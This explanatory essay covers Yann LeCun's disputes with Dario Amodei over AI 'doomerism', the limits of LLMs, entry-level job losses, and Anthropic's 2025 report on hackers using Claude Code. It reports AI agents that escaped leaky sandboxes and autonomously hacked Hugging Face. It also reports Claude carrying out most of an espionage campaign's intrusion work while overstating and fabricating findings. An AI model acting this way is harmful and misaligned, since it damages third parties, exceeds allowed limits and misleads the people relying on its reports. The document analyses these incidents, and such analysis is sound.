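# Yann LeCun's criticisms of Dario Amodei and the dispute over AI "doomerism"

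## Why does LeCun call Amodei a "doomer", and what does Amodei answer?

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Since 2025 LeCun has repeatedly attacked Amodei in public for warning that AI could do enormous harm. He calls Amodei a "doomer", a usually hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to end in catastrophe. He also says Amodei is wrong about jobs and is frightening people so that governments will outlaw freely downloadable models. Amodei rejects the label, which angers him.

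### Two careers and two businesses

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris startup that had raised more than $1 billion by March 2026, according to WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*. AMI builds alternatives to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train LLMs to predict text, and often train them further to reason and act.

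Amodei came to AI from physics and biology. He was vice-president of research at OpenAI when it announced its GPT-2 model in 2019, left in late 2020 and co-founded Anthropic the next year. Anthropic competes to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and sells them as closed models. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's servers, so the developer can monitor what people do with it and cut off access. LeCun champions open-weight models, often loosely called "open source", whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

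Both men therefore have a financial stake in the argument. AMI's investors will have backed a successor early if LLMs stop improving, while Anthropic stands to gain if LLMs keep improving and governments grow nervous about open weights. But LeCun's doubts about LLMs predate his company. He was telling students not to work on them while his employer was spending heavily on them, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

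### The dilemma LeCun posted in June 2025

In June 2025, a user of Threads, Meta's social network, asked LeCun whether Amodei was an "AI Doomer", an "AI Hyper" or both. LeCun answered, "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'," in a post reproduced in The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) LeCun saw only two explanations for why Amodei would build a technology he fears. Either Amodei is "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he has a "huge superiority complex" and thinks that he alone is enlightened enough to have access to AI, while the masses are too stupid or immoral for it.

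LeCun then added a conclusion of his own: Amodei is "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

The charge of delusion is hard to reconcile with the charge of dishonesty, because a man who is deluded about a danger believes in it and so isn't lying when he warns of it. LeCun has moved between the two positions ever since. In October 2026 he called Amodei "completely deluded". In November he wrote on X that Amodei's "spiel since GPT-2" had always been about "hyping the dangers" so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would stay in control (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). In the comments under that post, he described the circle around Amodei as a kind of messianic cult that wants to rescue humanity from itself, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026, *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人*).

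The cult version of LeCun's criticism is probably the most coherent. It describes people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous and conclude that they must control it. But accepting it means dropping the claim that Amodei is a liar.

### What Amodei said, and to whom

Amodei gave his fullest reply to the doomer label on 30 July 2025, in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the *Big Technology* podcast. He was responding to several groups of people other than LeCun, whose name does not appear in the transcript that The Singju Post published.

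"I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei said, directing his anger at people on Twitter who "cheer for acceleration". He explained that his father died in 2006 after a long illness, and that within three or four years the cure rate for that disease rose from 50% to roughly 95%. Amodei had gone to Princeton to do theoretical physics, switched to biology partly because of his father, and later turned to AI because biology's problems seemed too complex for human researchers to solve unaided. So he thinks he knows better than most people how much harm a few years' delay can do. He also pointed to his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which describes ways AI could improve billions of lives. People who call him a doomer after that, he said, "completely lack any moral credibility".

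Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. When Kantrowitz raised this, Amodei called it an "outrageous lie" and said he had never said anything of the kind. He described Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which one company publicly adopts a safety practice and its rivals come under pressure to copy it. In a race to the bottom, companies compete to release products as fast as possible, and everyone loses no matter which company wins. His main example of a race to the top was the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer commits to stricter safeguards as its models grow more capable. He said Anthropic published the first one, and employees at other companies then used it to persuade their own leaders to do the same.

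Huang's complaint is nearly the same as LeCun's accusation of a superiority complex, so Amodei's reply to Huang also answers LeCun in substance. In a statement to Lichtenberg (2025) for *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, an Nvidia spokesperson still accused Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture", the shaping of rules to suit one firm or industry.

Amodei was just as scornful of people he regards as real doomers, meaning those who say they know there is no way to build AI safely. He said he had looked at their arguments and "they're a bunch of gobbledygook". He also accepted that AI models carry dangers, "including dangers to humanity as a whole". How well the label fits him depends on its definition. He did not say in the interview that catastrophe is likely, and he said he saw no evidence that the technology is beyond control. But LeCun uses the word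 more loosely, for people who publicly treat disaster as a real possibility, and that includes Amodei.

Amodei also said he would be proved wrong if models stopped improving, and he put the chance of that happening at some point in the following two years at "maybe 20 or 25%". If it did, he said, his warnings would look silly and people would make fun of him, and he was fine with that.

In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that "no doom is coming", but added that he was as concerned as before. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026) presented this as an answer to critics such as Huang, and the remarks it quoted do not name LeCun either. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown of AI development, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which quoted the Guardian.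 The claim that "he wants to slow things down", which had been part of the insult fourteen months earlier, would now be fair. But he had already said on the podcast that he would want to slow down "a lot" if models got a few years ahead while the methods for controlling them stood still.

### The explanation LeCun left out

LeCun's two explanations do not cover every case. Without lying or thinking himself uniquely fit for the job, someone can believe that AI is dangerous, that others will build it whatever he does, and that some of the builders should therefore be cautious. This is Amodei's stated position. He told Kantrowitz that if one company slowed down, the other companies and America's geopolitical adversaries would carry on. He described a "multi-party race" and spoke of "the inevitability of the technology".

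The argument needs two premises, and a critic can attack either.

Amodei argues that AI will be built even if one company declines to build it. LeCun comes closest to answering this in a June 2023 remark to the BBC, quoted by TechSpot: "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it." As advice to a single company, this misses Amodei's point. It works better as a prediction that developers across the industry will stop when they find a system unsafe, much as engineers do with other machines. This would require developers to notice the problem in time and be willing to lose ground to rivals who have not stopped.

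The other premise is that a careful company makes the race safer rather than just adding another fast competitor. Amodei has said that his group at OpenAI scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 to test reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains a model to follow people's intentions and that had not worked on the smaller GPT-1. This effort to make models safer also produced much stronger models, in the line that led to ChatGPT. Amodei concludes that safety and capability are too intertwined for anyone to work on just one, but a critic could cite the same history as evidence that cautious people speed up the race. The spread of responsible scaling policies supports Amodei's premise, though the account of how they spread is his own.

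LeCun's charge that Amodei feels superior is partly justified. Anyone who says that cautious people should be among the builders thinks that some people are more cautious than others, and Amodei plainly counts himself among the cautious. But this doesn't mean he thinks nobody else should have access. LeCun's better evidence is Amodei's wariness of open-weight models, because keeping models closed does determine who controls them. LeCun also claims that Amodei left OpenAI "because he wasn't going to have control". Amodei's own account is fairly similar. He said that training the models gave him no say over when the company released them, how it governed itself or what it told the public, and that he did not trust the sincerity of the people who made those decisions.

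### Is Amodei deluded about the power of LLMs?

LeCun's charge of delusion covers both the power and the danger of current systems. On power, he has argued for years that an LLM, because it learns only to predict text, never acquires a working model of how the world behaves. It therefore cannot predict the effects of an action, which it would need to do in order to plan. He also argues that it has no lasting memory and is reliable only on questions its training data already covers. In his view, making the model bigger widens that coverage but does not give it a working model of the world.

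LeCun told WIRED that the idea that extending LLMs will lead to human-level intelligence is "complete nonsense". In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei had described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If LeCun is right, extending LLMs will not produce it. Gamble records in *AI for the Real World* that when one of AMI's investors asked LeCun whether today's models are useful and have a market, he said yes. Asked whether they will take us to human-level intelligence, he said "Absolutely no".

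LeCun instead proposes a "world model", a system that learns from video and other sensory data how situations change, and can then predict the result of an action before taking it. There is some evidence for the approach. His team at Meta built V-JEPA, a model that learned basic physical intuition from video. The Decoder reported that it handled physics much better than LLMs that also process images, with far less training data. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published in October 2026, in which a small model with good training data represented the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. These results suggest that relying on text and size is an inefficient way to achieve physical understanding, but they do not show that LLMs cannot achieve it. LeCun himself has said that world models may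 take about a decade to mature (Fortune, 2025).

Amodei answered a related argument on the podcast. Kantrowitz quoted another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, who holds that LLMs are crippled because they stop learning once their training ends. Amodei replied that a Nobel laureate who could never read another textbook would be handicapped, but ten million such laureates would still make a lot of breakthroughs in biology. He added that reasoning had also looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success, had overcome it. He said models' scores on SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, had risen from about 3% to between 72% and 80% in some 18 months.

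The best test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checkers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sarcastically titled his post on the news *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using a 2021 term for LLMs that casts them as mere remixers of text.

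LeCun claims that LLMs cannot reason and are reliable only where their training data reaches. This result makes that claim very hard to defend, at least in mathematics, because no training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, objected that a gifted mathematician had guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. That is a good reason not to call the result general intelligence, but it gives little support to the view that the model cannot reason.

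LeCun responded by changing the subject, joking that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*). Robotaxis carry passengers in some cities, but they run on software that engineers designed for that one job, so the joke has some force against general-purpose models. LeCun's case has always been strongest on physical understanding, and a proof in number theory is not evidence either way about that.

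LeCun's larger claim is that scaling will never produce human-level intelligence, and one proof in one field does not refute that. Amodei's claim was about where AI was heading. He thought progress might stall, but it has not done so sixteen months into the two years he gave.

### Is he deluded about the danger?

An AI system can do serious damage without matching a human being, so Amodei could be right to worry even if LeCun is right about the ceiling on LLMs. LeCun addressed the danger itself in a *Fortune* interview published on 1 October 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about a recent string of incidents in which AI agents went rogue.

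LeCun blamed the alarm largely on effective altruism, a philosophical movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put great weight on the risk of AI catastrophe. He considers the movement "super toxic" and thinks that "paranoia" leads its adherents at AI companies to make bad decisions. He also said that Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement, but is "totally into it". He pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Amodei has denied being an adherent of effective altruism, though he and several of Anthropic's founders have attended its events.

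If LeCun is right about the influence, that would explain how Amodei came to his beliefs, but not show whether they are true. It also would not explain the views of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. Forlini noted that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

The incidents are better evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the break-in "totally preventable". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible.

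A leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then hacked another company, which Forlini said they did autonomously. LeCun says they were supposed to stay inside. So even on his account, agents can carry out a task faithfully and still do harm that their developer did not intend.

LeCun's explanation also weakens his 2023 assurance that people don't build what they realise is unsafe. He now says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, they can run unsafe systems without realising it, which strengthens Amodei's case for testing and outside scrutiny.

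Six months before the *Fortune* interview, LeCun had come close to saying something similar. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that taking actions without being able to predict their consequences is a very bad way to design a system, and that "it might be dangerous." By his own account of LLMs, that description fits every agent in the Hugging Face attack. LeCun wants to replace LLMs with world models, whereas Amodei wants to keep building them while companies test and restrain them.

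## Will AI eliminate half of entry-level office jobs?

Amodei's best-known forecast, about jobs, could come true even if LLMs never match people at everything, because AI would only have to do the routine work companies give to beginners. So far, young people in the occupations most exposed to AI are finding it harder to get hired, but the mass unemployment Amodei described has not appeared.

### What Amodei forecast

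Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. This is Axios's paraphrase, published in *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025. Amodei also described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He gave no probability for any of these outcomes.

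Later versions of the forecast were stronger. Amodei told Fox News that entry-level jobs "will be replaced by AI systems", according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*. *Dario Is Wrong*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes him as saying in the same interview that half of "all tech jobs" would be "completely wiped out", a far bigger claim for the tech industry than the loss of half its entry-level jobs.

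In a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He sounded more hopeful in May, when he suggested that automation might multiply what workers produce. In June he wrote in a policy paper that large and lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. He proposed wage insurance and, if demand for human labour fell permanently, a basic income (summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失*, 2026). In September Anthropic published three scenarios for American jobs. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) took its headline from the loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years. That share covers all white-collar jobs, not just entry-level ones, so by publishing it Anthropic neither confirmed nor withdrew the original estimate.

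### Why cheaper work can mean more work

Amodei's hopeful remarks in May drew on the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because steam became economical for more uses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, applies the idea to lawyers. If AI makes each lawyer ten times as productive, legal advice gets cheaper and people buy more of it.

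If AI lets each lawyer do ten times as much work, the effect on jobs depends on how much more legal work clients buy. If they buy ten times as much, the number of lawyers employed stays the same. If they buy twenty times as much, it doubles, and if they buy only five times as much, it halves.

Amodei himself raised the main objection, that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and an economy under that much strain might suffer a "big disruption". New demand and retraining both take time. The extra work may also go to experienced lawyers, while the document review that firms used to give to first-year associates disappears. Total employment in law could then grow, consistent with the Jevons paradox, even as entry-level jobs are lost as Amodei feared.

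### LeCun's three objections

LeCun responded on X in April 2026, when the Fox News clip was about six months old. "Dario is wrong," he wrote, adding that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labour market". Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026) also reports his reply to a user who noted the clip's age: "It's still wrong, destructive, and dangerous." He expanded on his argument in May, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

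LeCun says that AI researchers, himself included, are not experts on labour markets. They can judge what AI systems will soon be able to do, but he is right that how employers, prices and wages respond is a question for economists. Yet he makes labour-market predictions himself. He told Axios that the idea of AI erasing 20% of jobs is "ridiculously stupid", and he wrote on X that technological progress "never causes long-term mass unemployment". History supports him on this, but in past technological revolutions people moved into work that the machines couldn't do, and Amodei fears that AI will be able to do the new jobs too. LeCun's better argument is that new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains.

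LeCun also says that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". They do, and telling a company that AI can replace half its junior staff is close to a sales pitch. But the same interest can also make an executive sound optimistic about jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level job losses, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Business Insider, as relayed by 凤凰网, linked the industry's more optimistic tone to its upcoming stock-market listings. Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies perhaps 3% of the revenue from their models, which would cost Anthropic money.

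Finally, LeCun says the warnings themselves do harm. He told Axios that some high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will take their jobs and even cause human extinction, and he urged young people to go to college anyway. There is little evidence either way. *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) found no research on how job warnings affect high-school students and could cite only a Gallup poll in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 were anxious or angry about AI's development, up from 22% a year earlier. Amodei answers that workers are better off warned, but this is true only if the warning is roughly right.

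### What LeCun's economists say

On 20 April LeCun (2026) recommended listening to five economists: Philippe Aghion, Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and David Autor. They don't all agree with one another, and they support him less than he implies.

Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, comes closest to LeCun. He said in Toronto that widespread automation won't happen in the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026). A few days later he said Amodei may be overlooking how "messy" office jobs are. Even coding, translation and customer service, which he considers vulnerable, involve interpretation, empathy and problem-solving that are hard for AI. He also suspects technologists of "motivated reasoning". But he takes the stakes as seriously as Amodei does: "If we lose 20% of jobs in the United States, democracy won't survive" (Kashmir Reader, *Nobel economist challenges Anthropic CEO’s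 ‘white-collar bloodbath’ prediction*, 2026).

Brynjolfsson, of Stanford, has said he is puzzled by many of Acemoglu's projections on AI and productivity, according to Fortune (2026). A paper from the Carnegie Endowment groups participants in the debate by how soon they expect AI to do many tasks reliably and how strongly they expect new jobs to appear. It places Acemoglu among the "patient", Autor (with an asterisk) among the "excited" and Amodei among the "alarmed". Aghion is best known for work on creative destruction, in which innovation ruins old businesses while creating new ones. McAfee and Brynjolfsson wrote *The Second Machine Age* (2014), about how digital technology can enrich a society and still leave some workers behind. Neither idea produces an estimate for entry-level office jobs in 2030.

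In July 2026 Brynjolfsson helped organise a statement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), whose signatories include Acemoglu and the co-directors of MIT's Stone Center, among them Autor. It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and that the risks include "large-scale job displacement". The statement gives no figures like Amodei's, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) points out that the organisers won broad agreement by keeping the text vague. But LeCun had said two months earlier that there is "nothing qualitatively different" about this revolution, and at least three of his five economists have now signed a text that treats such a difference as a serious possibility.

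Economists generally lean towards LeCun's view on the total number of jobs. Of 16 economists The Wall Street Journal surveyed in June, eight expected AI to cause no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). But the total can stay the same even if there are fewer jobs for entry-level workers.

### The gap among young workers

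The most detailed evidence on beginners comes from Brynjolfsson's own team. The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks an LLM could help with or take over, splits the ranking into fifths, and compares workers of the same age across the groups.

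Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people in the exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer jobs than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 they had in November 2022). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13% and then 16%, came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

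Two details fit Amodei's account. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firing them, and it is concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to AI. But the gap shrinks once the team accounts for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The timing and pattern make it likely that AI caused some of it, but nobody can yet say how much.

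### Anthropic's own research

According to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), a tracker by Anthropic's economists showed no general rise in unemployment in occupations exposed to AI relative to others, but a drop of roughly 14% in the rate at which 22-to-25-year-olds found jobs in the exposed occupations.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in a July 2026 essay that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market and did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). He explained that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". Every occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue includes at least one task that Claude does not handle, so firms still need people to direct the work and catch mistakes. But he allowed that much larger disruption was possible if AI began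 to automate innovation.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's research exists to promote its chief executive's forecast. Yet Anthropic's own hiring looks more like what Amodei predicted. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), citing the company's own study, reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025. Anthropic tripled in size over the period, so the number of junior hires fell by less than their share, if it fell at all. As an AI developer, Anthropic is also hardly a typical employer.

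### Would unemployment reach 10%?

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among graduates aged 25 and over, it was 2.4%. These figures make the labour market look slightly stronger than it was. The number of people with jobs fell by about 120,000 over the year, and the unemployment rate fell only because the labour force (people working or looking for work) shrank by about a million.

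If half of entry-level office jobs vanished and nobody affected found other work, the unemployment rate would rise to 5.4%, on a rough estimate. The bureau counts 163.6 million people in work and 6.9 million unemployed, in a labour force of 170.5 million. It has no category for "entry-level office jobs", but their number can be roughly estimated from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*. In its payroll sample, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of jobs, and the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI accounted for 38.3%. If both shares hold nationally, and young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, they hold about 4.6 million jobs in the most exposed occupations. Losing half of those jobs would add 2.3 million people to the unemployed.

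Other definitions of "entry-level office job" give higher figures:

| Which jobs count | Number of jobs | Half of them | Resulting unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, most exposed fifth of occupations | 4.6 million | 2.3 million | 5.4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | 8.0 million | 4.0 million | 6.4% |
| Ages 22–25, every occupation | 12.1 million | 6.1 million | 7.6% |
| Number needed to reach 10% | 20.4 million | 10.2 million | 10% |
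| Number needed to reach 20% | 54.5 million | 27.2 million | 20% |

On the narrowest definition of entry-level office jobs, if half of each year's new graduates were also shut out, that would add about a third of a percentage point a year to unemployment, which would still be well below 10% in 2030. Unemployment would reach 10% only if entry-level office jobs made up about one in eight of all jobs, which is conceivable if the term includes junior and clerical staff of every age. It is not conceivable that they make up a third of all jobs, the share needed for 20% unemployment. Unemployment could therefore reach the upper end of Amodei's range only if AI also displaced experienced workers or the first job losses weakened the rest of the economy.

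### What would settle it by 2030

Amodei could be right that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear but wrong about overall unemployment, which could stay near 6%.

The 19% gap is the main figure to follow for entry-level workers. It widened by four points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, so it would have to widen faster to reach half by then. Amodei's case would be much stronger if the gap neared 50%, appeared just as clearly in national surveys and remained after the adjustment for education. If the gap stopped widening or closed while companies used far more AI, that would be strong evidence against him. Rising junior hiring in the most automated occupations would support the Jevons argument.

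Unemployment of 10% would not by itself confirm Amodei's prediction, because an ordinary recession could cause it. Workers exposed to AI would also have to fare clearly worse than others, and the losses would have to reach people over 30. Since 2023, however, unemployment has risen mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI, according to Stanford researchers cited by Axios. A low unemployment rate could also be misleading, because people who give up looking for work are not counted as unemployed. Amodei said only "could", so he would not be strictly refuted if there were no large job losses by 2030, but he would have badly misjudged how quickly AI would displace workers.

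## Was Anthropic's 2025 cyberattack report a scare story?

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to attack companies and government agencies, and that the AI had done most of the work. LeCun responded that people were using "dubious studies" to get open models outlawed. Anthropic overstated how independently Claude had acted, and it published too little for outsiders to check its claims. But it did not use the report to argue against open models, and attackers have since used AI in much the way the company predicted.

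### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. A group that Anthropic said was Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, and called the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

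Tactical work means the hands-on steps, such as scanning a network, finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. Anthropic inferred Claude's share of this work from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

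Anthropic gave two examples of how Claude and people divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. People therefore accounted for about 3–5% of the time in these examples, below the 10–20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to them overall. Anthropic does not say whether other stages needed more human time or the estimate measures something other than time.

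Anthropic disclosed some of the operation's limits. It wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. They also relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools rather than their own malware.

A day after publishing the report, Anthropic corrected its summary. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and it changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower.

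### Murphy's alarm and LeCun's reply

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, reacted to the news with "Guys wake the f up". He wrote that AI would "destroy us" sooner than people think unless Congress made regulating it a national priority "tomorrow", according to Common Dreams.

LeCun, then still at Meta, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". In the reply, quoted by The Stack, LeCun said they were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering".

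LeCun criticized both the quality of the research and the motive for publishing it. A company can publish sound research for selfish reasons, or poor research in good faith, so evidence for one criticism does little to settle the other.

### Was the report sound?

LeCun did not tell Murphy what he thought was wrong with the study, but security researchers had many complaints. The most common was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file hashes that defenders can search for on their own networks. A security specialist who writes as djnn said the paper "smells like bullshit" and that little of it could be verified. The security firm Volexity had shown that more disclosure was possible a month earlier, when it published indicators in a report on another group of hackers, believed to be linked to China, that it thought was using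 LLMs.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with whom it had agreements. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, repeated under oath at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees on 17 December 2025 that the company had shared them with partners, including rival AI labs. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). So some defenders got the information they needed, but the public still could not check Anthropic's account.

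Critics were just as suspicious of the autonomy figure. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. He asked why the models gave hackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. But the 80–90% is the share of the work that Claude did, however well or badly it went, and most of the attacks failed. Other people were getting results too. Researchers at New York University had used ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. At the December hearing Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, cited new Stanford research in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network.

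Klein's own account undermines Anthropic's headline more. He said that people built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. Claude also had to wait for a person to review its scouting results before continuing. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but added, "you still need a human operator. That's why we said it's not fully automatic". A tenfold gain for one operator is serious, but it is not an attack without substantial human intervention. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous", which is a better description than Anthropic's.

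Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the hackers "aren't inventing something new here". Anthropic concedes this. Graham testified that the campaign applied existing techniques at scale and produced no fundamentally new ones. Ars Technica asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. That depends on how much effort it saves on each attempt. An operator who could attack ten times as many targets, succeeding a fifth as often, would still break into twice as many. Nobody outside Anthropic has the figures to say whether anything like this happened.

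Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for who was responsible. Graham said the hackers pursued China's known targets and kept Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. Klein added that their infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, but said he couldn't disclose all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would pick a closely watched American model. She suggested the hackers wanted the attention.

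"Dubious" is therefore a fair description of the percentage and the claim about human intervention, but it is too strong for the basic finding that hackers used Claude to carry out much of a real espionage campaign. Anthropic's staff repeated that finding to Congress under oath.

### Was it part of a campaign against open models?

The hackers used a closed model, so the attack is odd evidence for banning open ones. Anthropic's report does not mention open-weight models. It recommends that security teams use AI for defence, that companies share threat information, and that AI developers keep improving detection and safeguards.

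Graham also asked Congress for faster government testing of models for abilities that threaten national security, better channels for sharing intelligence, AI tools for defenders, and restrictions to keep advanced chips away from China. None of this would outlaw open-weight models, though the chip request gives LeCun's criticism some support. Many of the new Chinese models are open-weight, as TechCentral.ie points out, so denying Chinese labs chips would weaken some of the main suppliers of open models. Graham's stated reason for the chip restrictions was that China could otherwise train models as good at hacking as America's, without the safeguards.

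A simpler suspicion is that Anthropic was advertising. In its report, Anthropic asks why anyone should keep releasing models that can be used for such attacks, and answers that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". One security consultant summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". A writer for Lawfare later made a similar point about OpenAI, writing that its apology for the Hugging Face break-in "doubles as an advertisement". The text of Anthropic's report fits a commercial motive better than a plot against open source. Senator Murphy called for regulation after reading about the attack, but his reaction doesn't show what Anthropic intended.

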